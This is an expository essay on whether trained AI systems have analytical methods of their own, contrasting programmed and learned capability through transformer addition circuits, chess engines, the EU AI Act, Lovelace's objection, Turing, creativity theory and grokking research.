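# Whether AI systems have their own analytical methods, and how pretrained capability differs from programmed capability

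## Programmed and trained capability

Computer systems get their abilities in two main ways. A programmer can write out the steps for a task, which the machine then executes, or engineers can train a neural network. In training, an optimisation procedure repeatedly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, until its outputs match a set of examples or earn a high score. The large language models behind today's AI assistants owe most of their abilities to training, and no person wrote the steps by which they translate a sentence or solve an equation. People dispute whether such steps ever count as an analytical method, and whether that method would belong to the system. The answer depends largely on what people contribute in each case, and addition is a simple enough task to show this in full.

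### One task done twice

To add 555 and 448, children learn to start at the right. 5 + 8 makes 13, so they write 3 and carry 1. The next column makes 5 + 4 + 1 = 10, so they write 0 and carry 1. The third column does the same, and the last carry becomes the leading 1 of 1003. A programmer can write this routine in a few lines of code that work for numbers of any length. The programmer specifies every step and leaves open only which numbers a user will enter.

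In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) got neural networks to add without writing an addition routine. They trained 46 small transformers (the type of network that underlies language models) on addition problems, subtraction problems or both, with the correct answers. They chose a vocabulary of 14 symbols, two or three layers for most of the networks, an unlimited supply of problems, a measure of error, and settings such as a learning rate of 0.00008.

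Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, sort choices of this sort into four ingredients: the architecture, the data, the objective and the learning rule. In its simplest form the learning rule is one line:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here θ(t) stands for all the weights after t updates, L for the error on the training data, ∇L for the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η for the size of the step. Each update moves the weights a small step in the direction opposite to ∇L to reduce the error. The formula contains nothing about columns or carries, and the designers do not specify how the finished network will handle them.

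The school routine would not work for these networks, because they produce their answers from left to right, and the leading 1 in 555 + 448 = 1003 depends on the rightmost column. When Quirke and colleagues inspected the trained networks, they found a different procedure, which sorts each column into one of three states. A column whose digits sum to 10 or more always produces a carry (state 1), and one whose digits sum to 8 or less never does (state 0). A sum of 9 is uncertain (state U), because it produces a carry only if one arrives from the right. The units column has nothing to its right, so it is always certain. The states then combine from left to right. A 0 or 1 stays as it is, and a U is replaced by the next column's state. The columns of 555 + 448 have the states U, U and 1. U and U give U, then U and 1 give 1, so the top column produces a carry and the answer begins with 1. The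 remaining digits follow from each column's own sum and the carry into it.

Of the 46 networks, 29 made fewer than ten errors in a million test questions. They could not have done this by memorizing answers, because there are 10 billion different five-digit sums, the networks had roughly 10 million weights, and every training step used fresh problems. To check that the networks compute in the way described, the researchers took a five-digit model, kept the 48 of its 152 components that their analysis had marked as useful, and overwrote the rest with average values. The model kept 94% of its accuracy (62% under a harsher version of the test), but it kept none when the 48 components were chosen at random. This is good evidence for the procedure, though this test used only one five-digit model.

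### Capability, method and heuristic

A *capability* is something a system can do, however it does it, such as adding two five-digit numbers with fewer than ten errors in a million. A *method* is a procedure that gives correct answers over a whole class of problems, including new ones. The carry routine is a method and, judging by the evidence above, so is the three-state procedure. A *heuristic* is a rule that works only on a limited range of cases.

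An earlier network learned a heuristic for addition. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, trained a single-layer transformer on 1.8 million of the 10 billion five-digit sums. To produce a digit in the middle of the answer, the network combines that digit's own column with the two columns to its right. This is enough for 45 + 55 = 100 but not for 445 + 555 = 1000, where a carry from the units has to reach the thousands, three columns away. The network was unreliable on sums of that kind. Quirke and Barez suppose that the small network lacked the capacity for both common and rare carries and learned only the common ones.

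Long runs of carries are rare in random sums, so this network still scored about 99%. An observer who saw only test results could easily have mistaken it for a system that had a method of addition and made occasional random errors. The pattern of the errors, together with an analysis of the network that predicted where they would fall, showed otherwise.

### Where a language model's abilities come from

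The adding networks learned the one task that their designers had picked. Language models go through a more general first stage, *pretraining*, in which the network learns to predict each next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. The text itself supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label it. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which explain which products fall under the EU's AI Act, give this as an example of self-supervised learning. The result is a *base model*, which may be able to add, translate or write code because doing so helped to predict text in which people did those things. The designers of the adding networks left the steps open, and in pretraining designers also largely leave open which tasks the model will be able to do.

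*Pretrained capability* is what a model can do because of the weights it learned in pretraining, before any further training. *Programmed capability* is what a system can do because a person wrote the steps.

Developers then train the base model further. They may show it examples of good answers, which shifts the weights towards producing similar answers. They may also use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model makes attempts, a scoring procedure rewards some of them, and training adjusts the weights to make the rewarded kind more likely. Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning adds to what the model learned in pretraining.

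*Prompting* does not change the model's weights. A prompt is the text the model receives before it answers, with instructions, background and perhaps a few worked examples, and it affects the model only while that text is present. The *harness* is an ordinary program around the model that assembles the prompts, keeps a memory of earlier work, runs tools such as a calculator or a web browser, and retries after a failure. People usually write the harness line by line, and it can raise or lower a model's test scores considerably.

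An assistant's ability to add two long numbers correctly may come from any of four places: the model's weights, a prompt in which the user spelled out the carry routine for the model to follow, a calculator to which the harness passed the numbers, or a file, such as a short script that the model wrote last week and the harness loaded again today. Deleting the file removes that route to the answer but leaves the weights unchanged, and the calculator still works if the model is replaced. The script is hard to place in any two-way division because it is code that people can read line by line, but no person wrote it.

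### Deep Blue and AlphaZero

Most working systems combine programmed and trained parts, and the history of computer chess shows how. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997, was mostly programmed. In *Deep Blue*, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) attribute its success to several factors, including a single-chip search engine, massively parallel hardware and a complex evaluation function, the formula that scores a position.

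*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how programs of this family work, using the 2016 version of the chess engine Stockfish, whose architecture it calls very similar to Deep Blue's. People choose the features of a position that matter, such as material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety. Each feature has a numerical weight, and the position's score is the weighted sum. The program then looks ahead through millions of positions, assuming that each side picks its best move, and skips lines of play that it can prove to be inferior. Even in Stockfish, the developers set the feature weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning.

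AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind presented in the same 2017 paper, keeps the look-ahead and replaces the formula. A neural network takes in a position and produces two things: a probability for each possible move, **p**, and an estimate v of how the game will end. A search procedure that people wrote uses these numbers to decide which lines to explore. In training, the program played against itself from random beginnings, and after each game the weights changed so as to reduce

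l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises the gap between the predicted result v and the real result z, which is −1, 0 or +1. The second pulls the network's move probabilities towards **π**, the move probabilities that the search produced by looking ahead. The third keeps the weights small. The second term trains the network to propose immediately the moves that the search took many simulated games to find, so the next round of search starts from better proposals.

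| Component | Deep Blue and Stockfish (2016) | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the game | People | People |
| Search procedure | People, with many chess-specific additions | People, in a general form that also serves for other games |
| Which moves to examine first | People, through hand-made rules | Training |
| Score of a position | People chose the features; hand and automatic tuning set the weights | Training |
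| Objective and learning rule | None needed for play | People |

AlphaZero examined 80 thousand chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish. In a 100-game match, on very different hardware, AlphaZero won 28 games and lost none. Silver and colleagues attribute this to the network's ability to steer the search towards promising lines. AlphaZero's strength came from both the trained network and the search, which people had written, so it is incomplete to say only that its chess was "learned".

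People can only program what someone is able to write down. Chess already had a programmed approach that worked when training was applied to it, but Go did not. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), no scientist managed to find successful heuristics for Go, so programs had to learn from records of human games and later from self-play.

### How the two kinds differ in practice

Ordinary code usually has an author who had a reason for each step. Ada Lovelace's nineteenth-century objection, that a machine does only what people know how to order it to do, applies easily to the carry routine. The three-state procedure has no such author, but the designers did influence it. When their first networks failed on sums with long carries, they added more of these sums to the training data. This shaped what the network learned, although the designers never specified the procedure and did not know beforehand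 what form it would take.

As Simon and colleagues point out, trained networks are hard to understand because they are complex, not because anything is hidden. Engineers can record every weight and every intermediate value. Even so, it took a research project to work out how networks of just two or three layers do addition, a task whose correct answers everybody knows. What researchers learn about one network also applies only partly to others. In all 27 accurate networks that did addition, alone or with subtraction, Quirke and colleagues found the same overall procedure, but which component did which job varied from one network to the next. A large program can also be too complex for any one person to understand, but its source code is divided into units that people chose and named.

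Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022) observe in *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* that a conventional specification is a hard rule, so a single output that violates it is a bug. A trained model will make occasional mistakes, so engineers instead measure how often it fails at a particular kind of case, such as recognising pedestrians in wheelchairs. (Yang and colleagues use the word "capability" for the requirement itself, as engineers commonly do.) This difference comes partly from the tasks, not only from how the systems were made. Arithmetic gives an exact standard for a trained adder just as it does for a hand-written one. People tend to use training when they cannot write the standard down; for example, nobody has a complete definition of what a pedestrian looks like.

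Programmed and trained capabilities differ more sharply in how they are corrected. A programmer who finds the faulty line in a carry routine edits it, and can often show that the fix covers every case of the same kind. Quirke and colleagues corrected their networks by training them on better data, then had to test again to see what had changed. One of their experiments shows how little a trained skill behaves like an imported addition function, which a programmer would expect to leave unchanged. They copied the weights of an accurate adding network into a larger one and trained the larger network on a mixture of 80% subtraction and 20% addition. This worked well when the copied weights were free to change, but accuracy fell when the researchers restored the original values every 100 steps.

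Trained systems can fail systematically. The one-layer adder failed on a definable class of sums, but nobody had specified that class in advance, so it had to be discovered. Ordinary test scores can be a poor guide to where a system will fail. Yang and colleagues trained 100 copies of BERT, an older language model, to tell favourable product reviews from unfavourable ones, changing only the random seed. The copies were similarly accurate on the product category they had trained on, but their accuracy varied on ten others. Adding tests of specific abilities, such as handling negation, improved predictions of accuracy in only five of those ten categories.

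### The line in European law

The EU's AI Act distinguishes AI systems from other software in a way that is close to the distinction between trained and programmed systems. Article 3(1) covers a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Recital 12 excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The recital also says that inference includes deriving models or algorithms from data, and the European Commission reads "infers how to" as referring to the phase in which developers build the system, so training a network counts as inference. A language model qualifies as an AI system even if its weights never change after release, because the definition allows for adaptation in use but doesn't require it.

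The Act's definition of AI does not fully match the distinction between programmed and trained systems. It also covers "logic- and knowledge-based" systems, and the Commission's example is the early expert system for medical diagnosis, which draws conclusions from rules that doctors supplied. Such a system is programmed for the purposes of this distinction, but the law still counts it as AI. The definition also leaves out some trained systems. The Commission excludes established techniques such as linear regression when they are used to speed up or approximate conventional optimisation. It also excludes forecasts that merely repeat a past average, though it grants that these may technically count as machine learning.

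The Commission excludes from the definition of an AI system a chess program that combines minimax search (the look-ahead in which each side picks its best move) with a heuristic evaluation, because such a program doesn't need to learn from data. Deep Blue closely fits that description, while AlphaZero, which learned from reward, would presumably qualify as an AI system. Yet in the same guidelines the Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make something an AI system, and it does not explain why a chess program's search falls short when an expert system's chain of rules suffices. The Commission warns against applying the definition mechanically, and when it published the first version of the guidelines in February 2025, it promised to update them in the light of experience. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union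 can interpret the definition authoritatively.

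## What would make a method the system's own

European law sorts systems by how people built them and does not have to decide whom a learned method belongs to. Disputes over that question are much older than neural networks. Ada Lovelace translated an account of the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed, and added long notes. In Note G of Menabrea and Lovelace's *Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage, Esq* (1843), she warned against exaggerated ideas of the machine's powers. She wrote that the Engine had no pretensions to originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform."

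### Lovelace's objection as an argument

Lovelace was writing about a machine that people would instruct step by step. To reach trained networks, her remark needs an extra premise about training. The full argument then runs:

1. A machine does only what people know how to order it to do.
2. Training is a way of giving orders, because people choose the architecture, the data, the objective and the learning rule.
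3. Whatever a machine does on people's orders originates with those people.
4. So a trained machine originates nothing, and any method it uses belongs to the people who trained it.

Ordering a machine to do something can mean specifying its steps or starting a process that will produce them. Quirke and colleagues knew how to order the training of their adding networks, but they could not have ordered the three-state carry procedure, because they learned of it only by inspecting the finished networks. If ordering means specifying steps, training is not a way of giving orders. If it also includes starting a process with an unknown outcome, the first premise is true of every computer, but it no longer follows that the people who gave the orders supplied the method.

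The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden makes a similar point about the saying that computers do only what their programs tell them to do. In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), she grants that a computer can do only what its program enables it to do, but adds that if programmers could explicitly tell it what to do, there would be no bugs. Her example is AARON, a drawing and painting program whose author, the painter Harold Cohen, called himself a first-class colourist and AARON a world-class one.

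Lovelace's text, which *Ada Lovelace* (2012) reprints in full, is more careful than the objection people have drawn from it. She accepted that the Engine could "follow analysis" and denied only that it could anticipate analytical relations or truths. She also expected that adapting formulae to the machine would lead to new insights into the science itself. Douglas Hartree, a builder of early computing machines, later pointed out that nothing she wrote rules out a machine that learns.

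### Surprise and the child machine

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, agreed with Hartree and added his own replies. He restated the objection as the claim that a machine can never surprise us, and reported that machines often surprised him, for instance when he had hastily assumed that two voltages were equal. He argued that people who think otherwise assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. This reply challenges the use of "know" in the first premise, because a person can know how to give an order without knowing what will come of it.

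A system's ability to surprise its users does little to show that its methods are its own. A pocket calculator can surprise its user with the product of two eight-digit numbers, although engineers wrote every step. Turing expected critics to say that such surprises reflect no credit on the machine. He answered that finding something surprising takes the same creative act whether it comes from a man, a book or a machine. But readers credit a surprising book to its author, so we cannot infer from someone's surprise where the surprising thing originated.

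Sylvie Delacroix, a professor of law and ethics, argues in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Can computers surprise us?* (2021) that surprise and originality overlap only occasionally. Her example is "move 37" by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. No expert had anticipated the move's value, and it forced experts to rethink their understanding of the game. Yet in *Computing machinery, surprises and originality*, she calls it "generative" and not original, because the program only had to operate within the rules of Go. Surprise also depends on the audience. In *The Lovelace Effect* (2024), Natale and Henrickson study AICAN, an art-generating system, and argue that the setting in which people meet such a system helps make it seem creative.

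Turing's other reply is much stronger. He guessed that a machine would need at most about a billion binary digits of storage to pass for a person in conversation. At his own pace of a thousand digits of program a day, sixty people would need fifty years to write that much. He suggested instead writing a program for a child's mind and educating it, partly by reward and punishment. Events shortly before a punishment would become less likely to recur, and events before a reward more likely, which is the basic idea of reinforcement learning. He wrote that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

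The child machine counts against the premise that training is a way of giving orders, since a teacher who does not know the pupil's procedure can hardly have ordered it. Turing also asked how a machine's rules can change if they completely describe how it will react to anything that happens to it. He answered that the rules changed by learning are more limited and temporary than the rules that stay fixed, and compared the arrangement to the Constitution of the United States. The adding networks fit this well, since their update formula stayed the same throughout training, while the carry procedure was learned and could have been lost. In 1950 this was mostly a proposal. Turing had taught one such machine a few things, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

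He also wrote that nobody can be certain their own original work did not grow from what they had been taught. If the credit for a result always belonged to whoever gave the instruction, schoolteachers could claim their pupils' discoveries.

### The Lovelace Test

In Turing's proposed test, a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, complained that this had led people to write programs designed to trick the judges, and proposed a test based instead on what a system's designers know. Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, sets out their test as three conditions: the system produces an output, it does so through a process it can repeat (so that a hardware fault doesn't count), and neither its designer nor anyone else with the designer's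 knowledge and resources can explain how it produced the output.

Suppose engineers train a large network on a fixed list of 10,000 multiplications until it reproduces every answer on the list but gets almost nothing else right. When asked for 417 × 286, which is on the list, it always returns 119,262. The engineers inspect its millions of weights and cannot explain how it produces that number. The network seems to pass the Lovelace Test, although it has only stored an answer that somebody gave it.

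The engineers might object that they can explain the output, because the answer was on the list and training made the network reproduce the list. If that explanation is enough, the network fails the test, but it is hard to see what could pass. Riedl reports the criticism that no system can pass, because anyone able to build one could explain its output given enough time, and for a learning system could work out which data the output required. Whether a system passes therefore depends on how detailed the explanation has to be, which the three conditions don't specify.

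Selmer Bringsjord discussed neural networks in an interview for *Thinking Machines?* (2020), from Mind Matters, a site whose publisher champions human exceptionalism. He conceded that black boxes meet the criterion of being unexplained, but refused to count them because, he said, the functions they learn are simple and already known. His examples were Go, where people can define perfect play, and keeping a car in its lane, which is simpler still. A good novel would impress him, provided he could verify that nobody had stored any of it in the machine.

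That proviso concerns copying, and the designers' ignorance does not satisfy it. His point about known functions also conflates functions with methods. A function specifies the right answer to each question, while a method is a way of reaching that answer. The adding networks' designers knew the function the networks had to learn, but not the procedure the networks used. In Go, a complete search of the game would define perfect play, but Delacroix puts the search space at about 10^170, so the definition is little help in choosing a move. Bringsjord may be right that a famous old task is a poor place to look for an original task, but a system could still have its own method for it.

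It is also odd to make originality depend on what designers can explain. By that standard, the adding networks stopped being original when Quirke and colleagues worked out how they add, even though their weights had not changed. Mathematicians can explain their proofs line by line, and nobody considers the proofs less original for it. A lack of explanation is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for originality, though it does suggest that the designers did not write the steps themselves.

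Riedl's own version, Lovelace 2.0, drops the question of explanation. A human evaluator asks for a story, picture or other artefact that meets a set of constraints, and adds another constraint each time the system succeeds. His example is a love story in which aliens kidnap the boy and a talking cat helps the girl save the world. The system only has to do as well as an unskilled person, and a referee rejects requests that an average person could not meet. The score is the average number of rounds the system passes across evaluators. Riedl wrote before today's language models and judged that no existing story generator could pass. His test is much harder to pass with stored answers, because the evaluator invents the constraints on the spot, but it does not show who came up with the method for meeting them.

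### New to whom, and in what way

If copying disqualifies a method, it matters to whom an idea must be new. Boden separates *P-creativity* (psychological), which covers valuable ideas new to the person who has them, from *H-creativity* (historical), which covers only those that nobody has had before. *Creativity in a Nutshell* gives the example of a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares the healing power of sleep with someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. She is still creative, even though Shakespeare had the idea first. One might hesitate to say so if an adult had been discussing the subject with her and had mentioned one of the key ideas.

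For a trained system, the training data correspond to that adult. A network that works out a known algorithm from only problems and answers resembles the girl who had never read the play. If its training text described the algorithm, the network may just be repeating what it read. The psychological sense of novelty is the relevant one for asking where a system got its method, though the historical sense matters when a laboratory announces a discovery.

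Boden also distinguishes three ways of arriving at new ideas. Most of her examples come from the arts and the natural sciences, but mathematics has good ones too.

*Combining* puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way. For example, the first n odd numbers always add up to n², as in 1 + 3 = 4 and 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. Combining the arithmetic with a picture makes the reason easy to see. Enlarging a square of dots from side n − 1 to side n requires a border along two adjacent sides, and that border takes 2n − 1 dots, which is the next odd number.

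*Exploring* means finding something new within an accepted set of rules, which Boden calls a conceptual space. Greek geometers drew figures with only a straightedge and a compass, and could construct regular polygons with 3, 5 and 15 sides, among others. In 1796 Carl Friedrich Gauss showed that the same tools can also be used to construct a regular polygon with 17 sides, which the rules had allowed for two thousand years without anyone noticing.

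*Transforming* changes the rules, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. Sixteenth-century algebraists had a formula for cubic equations. For x³ = 15x + 4 it gives

x = ∛(2 + √−121) + ∛(2 − √−121)

which was nonsense as long as negative numbers had no square roots. Rafael Bombelli calculated with √−1 anyway. Since (2 + √−1)³ = 2 + √−121, the two cube roots are 2 + √−1 and 2 − √−1, and their sum is 4. That is a correct solution, because 4³ = 64 = 15 × 4 + 4. Giving up one rule had produced a new kind of number, and an ordinary answer to an ordinary equation showed that it was worth having.

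Boden concedes that the line between exploring and transforming is blurred, since even a trivial rule change makes something possible that wasn't before. She argues that a program may include rules for changing its other rules, so she rejects the common belief that a computer can never get past exploring because its program fixes its rules. Evolutionary programs make random changes to their own rules and keep the best results, and an early one evolved a working procedure for sorting numbers.

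Transformation would in any case be too strict a requirement for having a method of one's own. Boden says professional scientists and artists spend nearly all their time exploring within existing rules. Gauss's result on the 17-sided polygon was his own, even though he didn't change the rules of geometric construction.

### The data, the objective and the self

The most common complaint about language models is that whatever method they use was already in the data. Data can contain a method by describing it, as a textbook describes the carry routine. Developers train language models on a great deal of such text, so the complaint will often be right, and answering it requires evidence about the particular method. A list of sums with correct answers, by contrast, describes no procedure. The answers don't single one out either, because the school routine and the three-state procedure agree on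 every sum. Something else must have determined which of them the network would use, and the left-to-right order of the output was one factor.

Fung (2025), in *Against Machine Originality*, an undergraduate essay defending Lovelace, broadens the complaint. He argues that anything original in the output of systems such as ChatGPT is an extension of human design, because the systems depend entirely on data that people selected and on training that people designed. Fung considers the objection that parents and teachers also select what a child learns. He replies that children can revise their goals and interests, while people decide in advance what counts as a better response from ChatGPT. This difference is real, but it concerns how much say the learner has and does not show that the teacher supplied the method. Fung also writes as if a design that fully determines what a machine learns must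 have specified it, but the design of the adding networks determined what they learned without specifying it.

A second complaint is that the designers chose the objective. They usually did. AlphaZero's designers decided that winning should count, much as an examination board decides what earns marks, and neither decision says how to win or how to solve the problem. Turing supplies a way of putting a number on this. If a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, he observed, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A thousand verdicts of "right" or "wrong" therefore carry at most a thousand bits, about as much as 125 characters of plain text. If a system ends up with a procedure that takes ten pages to write down, those verdicts cannot have dictated it. The rest must have come from the state in which the system began,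 from the problems themselves, or from its own trial and error. (Pretraining on text is a far wider channel, so the bound gives little protection there.)

Boden describes an experiment whose result was far from what its designers intended. A team at the University of Sussex used an evolutionary program to develop oscillator circuits in real hardware, but ended up with a primitive radio receiver that picked up a signal from a nearby computer monitor and modified it. The receiver was unreliable because its behaviour depended on accidents such as a soldering iron left plugged in on a nearby workbench.

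The complaint about objectives has some force when finding the question is harder than answering it. The BACON programs, which Herbert Simon's group began developing in the 1970s, recovered Boyle's law and Kepler's third law from historical data. Their programmers had primed them to look for mathematical relationships, starting with the simplest. Boden says that the programs were "spoon-fed" the questions, although they found the answers themselves. She suggests that the great step for Galileo and his successors was to ask whether mathematics describes physical events at all. A system that answers a question people gave it may deserve credit only for the method.

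Others object to the word "own" because they think only something with a self, or with understanding, can own a method. Boden regards the question of whether a computer could "really" be creative as philosophical and, for now, unanswerable, because it depends on unresolved disputes about meaning, consciousness and what belongs to the moral community. Turing faced a similar objection from the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who held that a machine would have to write a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that this standard, taken strictly, would leave everyone in doubt about everyone else's mind. He noted that in practice people use an oral exam to find out whether someone understands something or has learned it "parrot fashion".

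An oral examination is good evidence, but it can't be conclusive. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) lists a counterexample by the philosopher Ned Block among the standard objections to Turing's test. Block imagined a machine that could pass without thinking at all, by looking up its answers in a vast table. Evidence from conversation therefore has to be combined with evidence about how the system produces its answers.

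The everyday sense of "own" is less demanding. When people say that a dog has its own way of opening the garden gate, they mean that nobody taught the dog to do it that way and that it works. They can say this without a theory of whether dogs have selves. This sense is enough for asking who or what a method came from and how far one can rely on it.

Part of the stronger demand is still worth keeping. Delacroix distinguishes operational autonomy, which a pupil who has mastered long division has, from creative autonomy, which requires the ability to interpret and rework shared expectations. Turing thought that a machine could, in a limited way, be its own subject matter by helping to make up its own programs or predicting the effect of changes to its structure. Turing's version is a weaker requirement, and people can check for it without first solving the problem of consciousness.

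Defenders of machines like to compare a network to a taught person. Schooling does not make a pupil's ability to divide any less real, so training should not make a network's ability less real either. That seems right, but the comparison also counts against them, because nobody calls long division the pupil's own method when people worked it out long before she was born. Her own method would be something like a shortcut she found for dividing by 25, which is to multiply by 4 and then divide by 100. Likewise, a network that learned long division from textbooks can really divide, but the method isn't its own. The pupil may also be able to do things that the network cannot, such as saying which steps she is taking and dropping them when they don't suit the problem. But people have limits of this kind too, since hardly anyone can say how they recognise a face.

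### Four conditions

These arguments leave four separate conditions to check in a method. None of the writers above proposed them as a set. This report groups them provisionally so that different kinds of evidence can be applied to each one separately.

*Origin* requires that no person wrote the method into the system or specified that the system should use it. This part of Lovelace's objection still holds. *Novelty* requires that the system could not have copied the method from its training data. The memorising network passed the Lovelace Test because the test lacks this condition. *Generality* requires that the method works on cases unlike those the system trained on. The accidental radio probably would not have met this condition. The AI researcher François Chollet has based a measure of intelligence on this kind of generalisation. *Control* requires that the system can select, describe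 and revise the method. The description must be accurate, not merely fluent, because language models sometimes describe a different way of adding from the one they use.

Four simple cases show how the conditions come apart.

| Case | Origin | Novelty | Generality | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | No, engineers wrote the steps | Does not apply, as there are no training data | Yes, for any numbers that fit | No |
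| Table of answers that a network memorised | Yes, but trivially | No, every answer is a copy | No | No |
| Network that learned a textbook algorithm from text | Yes, nobody specified it | No, the text described it | Only tests can show | Only tests can show |
| Student who learned long division at school | No, a teacher specified the steps | No | Yes | Largely |

These conditions do not measure how good a system is at something. The student is competent despite failing on origin and novelty, and the calculator, which has no method of its own, is the most reliable of the examples. The memorised table is not strictly a method, because it cannot answer a new question. It meets the origin condition only in the sense that nobody designed how the weights store the answers.

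The network with the textbook algorithm is the hardest to judge. If a second network learned exactly the same steps from problems and answers alone, only the second would meet the novelty condition, even though a researcher who examined the inside of both would find no difference. Judging novelty therefore requires knowing what was in the training data, which outsiders seldom know for large language models.

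A method can also be a system's own to different degrees. One that meets the conditions of origin, novelty and generality is the system's own in roughly the way that opening the gate is the dog's. If the system can also choose the method, explain it correctly and improve it, the method comes close to what people mean by their own methods. The three-state adders fall well short of that. They meet the conditions of origin and novelty, because nobody specified their procedure and their training data held only problems and answers. Their test questions were new but of the same kind as those in training, so it remains open whether their method is general. They do not fully meet the condition of control, because they have no way to describe anything they do.

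## Methods found inside networks trained for one task

Researchers have reverse-engineered several single-task networks, including the three-state adders. The one they understand best does *modular addition*, the kind of addition used on a clock. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock because the count starts again after 12, which mathematicians write as 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12). The count can restart at any whole number, called the modulus. For a modulus p there are only p² pairs of numbers to add, so researchers can check a network on every one of them.

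### Generalising long after memorising

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on part of a table for addition or another operation, then tested them on the remaining entries. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol. Nothing in the symbols indicated that 6 follows 5, or even that they stood for numbers, so the network had to learn their properties from how they combined.

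In their main example, Power and colleagues trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. It answered the training questions almost perfectly within 1,000 updates, but it showed hardly any sign of generalising to the other half until about 100,000 updates, and it needed nearly a million to get almost everything right. If training had stopped after 10,000 updates, the network would have seemed able only to memorise. Power and colleagues named the delayed jump *grokking*.

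The delay was typical when the network had barely enough examples to generalise. With more data, accuracy on the training questions and on the new ones rose more closely together. For some tables, the networks did not learn to fill in the missing entries in the time available. With x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they only memorised the training entries, even when they had seen 95% of the table.

A late jump in accuracy doesn't prove that a network has found a method. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced late jumps on tasks involving images, language and molecules, and eliminated the delay in arithmetic. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found late jumps in linear regression and other models that are not neural networks. The jump shows when a model began to generalise, but researchers have to look inside the model to learn how.

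### Addition by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, examined a one-layer transformer trained to add numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, or about 3,800, and it learned to answer the others after about 10,000 passes through the training set. The procedure they found in its weights treats numbers as angles, like the hours on a 12-hour clock.

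Each hour on the clock takes up 30 degrees, so 7 is at 210 degrees and 8 is at 240 degrees. These add up to 450 degrees, which is a full turn plus 90 degrees, the position of 3. This is correct, since 7 + 8 = 15 and 15 − 12 = 3. Adding angles requires no separate step to subtract 12, because a full turn leads back to the starting point.

The network does not work with the angles themselves. It represents a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is the angle for one step (30 degrees on the clock), and combines two numbers by means of two identities from school trigonometry:

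cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For 7 the cosine is −0.87 and the sine −0.5, and for 8 they are −0.5 and −0.87. The identities then give a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1, so the angle is 90 degrees.

To turn this into an answer, the network gives every candidate c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which it can calculate from the two values it already has. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. Its neighbours come close, however. For 7 + 8 the candidates 2 and 4 both score 0.87, so a little noise could produce a wrong answer. The network therefore repeats the calculation with several values of w, as if it had several clocks whose hands move at different speeds, and adds up the scores. On the 12-hour clock, a second hand that moves 150 degrees per hour already helps a great deal:

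| Candidate c for 7 + 8 | Score at 30 degrees per step | Score at 150 degrees per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Adding another hand to the first increases the right answer's lead over the next-best answer from 0.13 to 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined used five of 56 possible speeds.

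### Testing the explanation

A resemblance to trigonometry would not have shown that the network used it, because people who look for waves in a large set of numbers may well find some. Nanda and colleagues therefore also intervened in the network. Removing any one of the five speeds from its output raised the error considerably, and without all five the network did no better than chance. Removing everything except the five speeds slightly improved its performance. They then replaced the network's scores with a weighted sum of five cosine waves of the form cos(w(a+b−c)). The sum accounted for 95% of the variation in the scores and had a lower test error than the network.

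This is stronger evidence than Quirke and colleagues had for the three-state procedure, because their five-digit adder lost some accuracy when they cut it down to the parts they could explain. Still, 79 of the 512 neurons in the network's main processing layer did not closely fit the predicted form.

Because the researchers knew what the finished procedure looked like, they could search for it in earlier stages of training. They measured how well the network did when it could use only the five speeds, and how well it did on its training questions without them. Up to about pass 1,400, the network was memorising. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the rotation procedure gradually took shape, while the error on new questions hardly changed. The network began to get new questions right only after that, as the memorised answers faded. Anyone relying on test scores would have dated the procedure thousands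 of passes too late. However, Nanda and colleagues could reconstruct this history only afterwards, and they had no general way to predict when a jump in accuracy would come.

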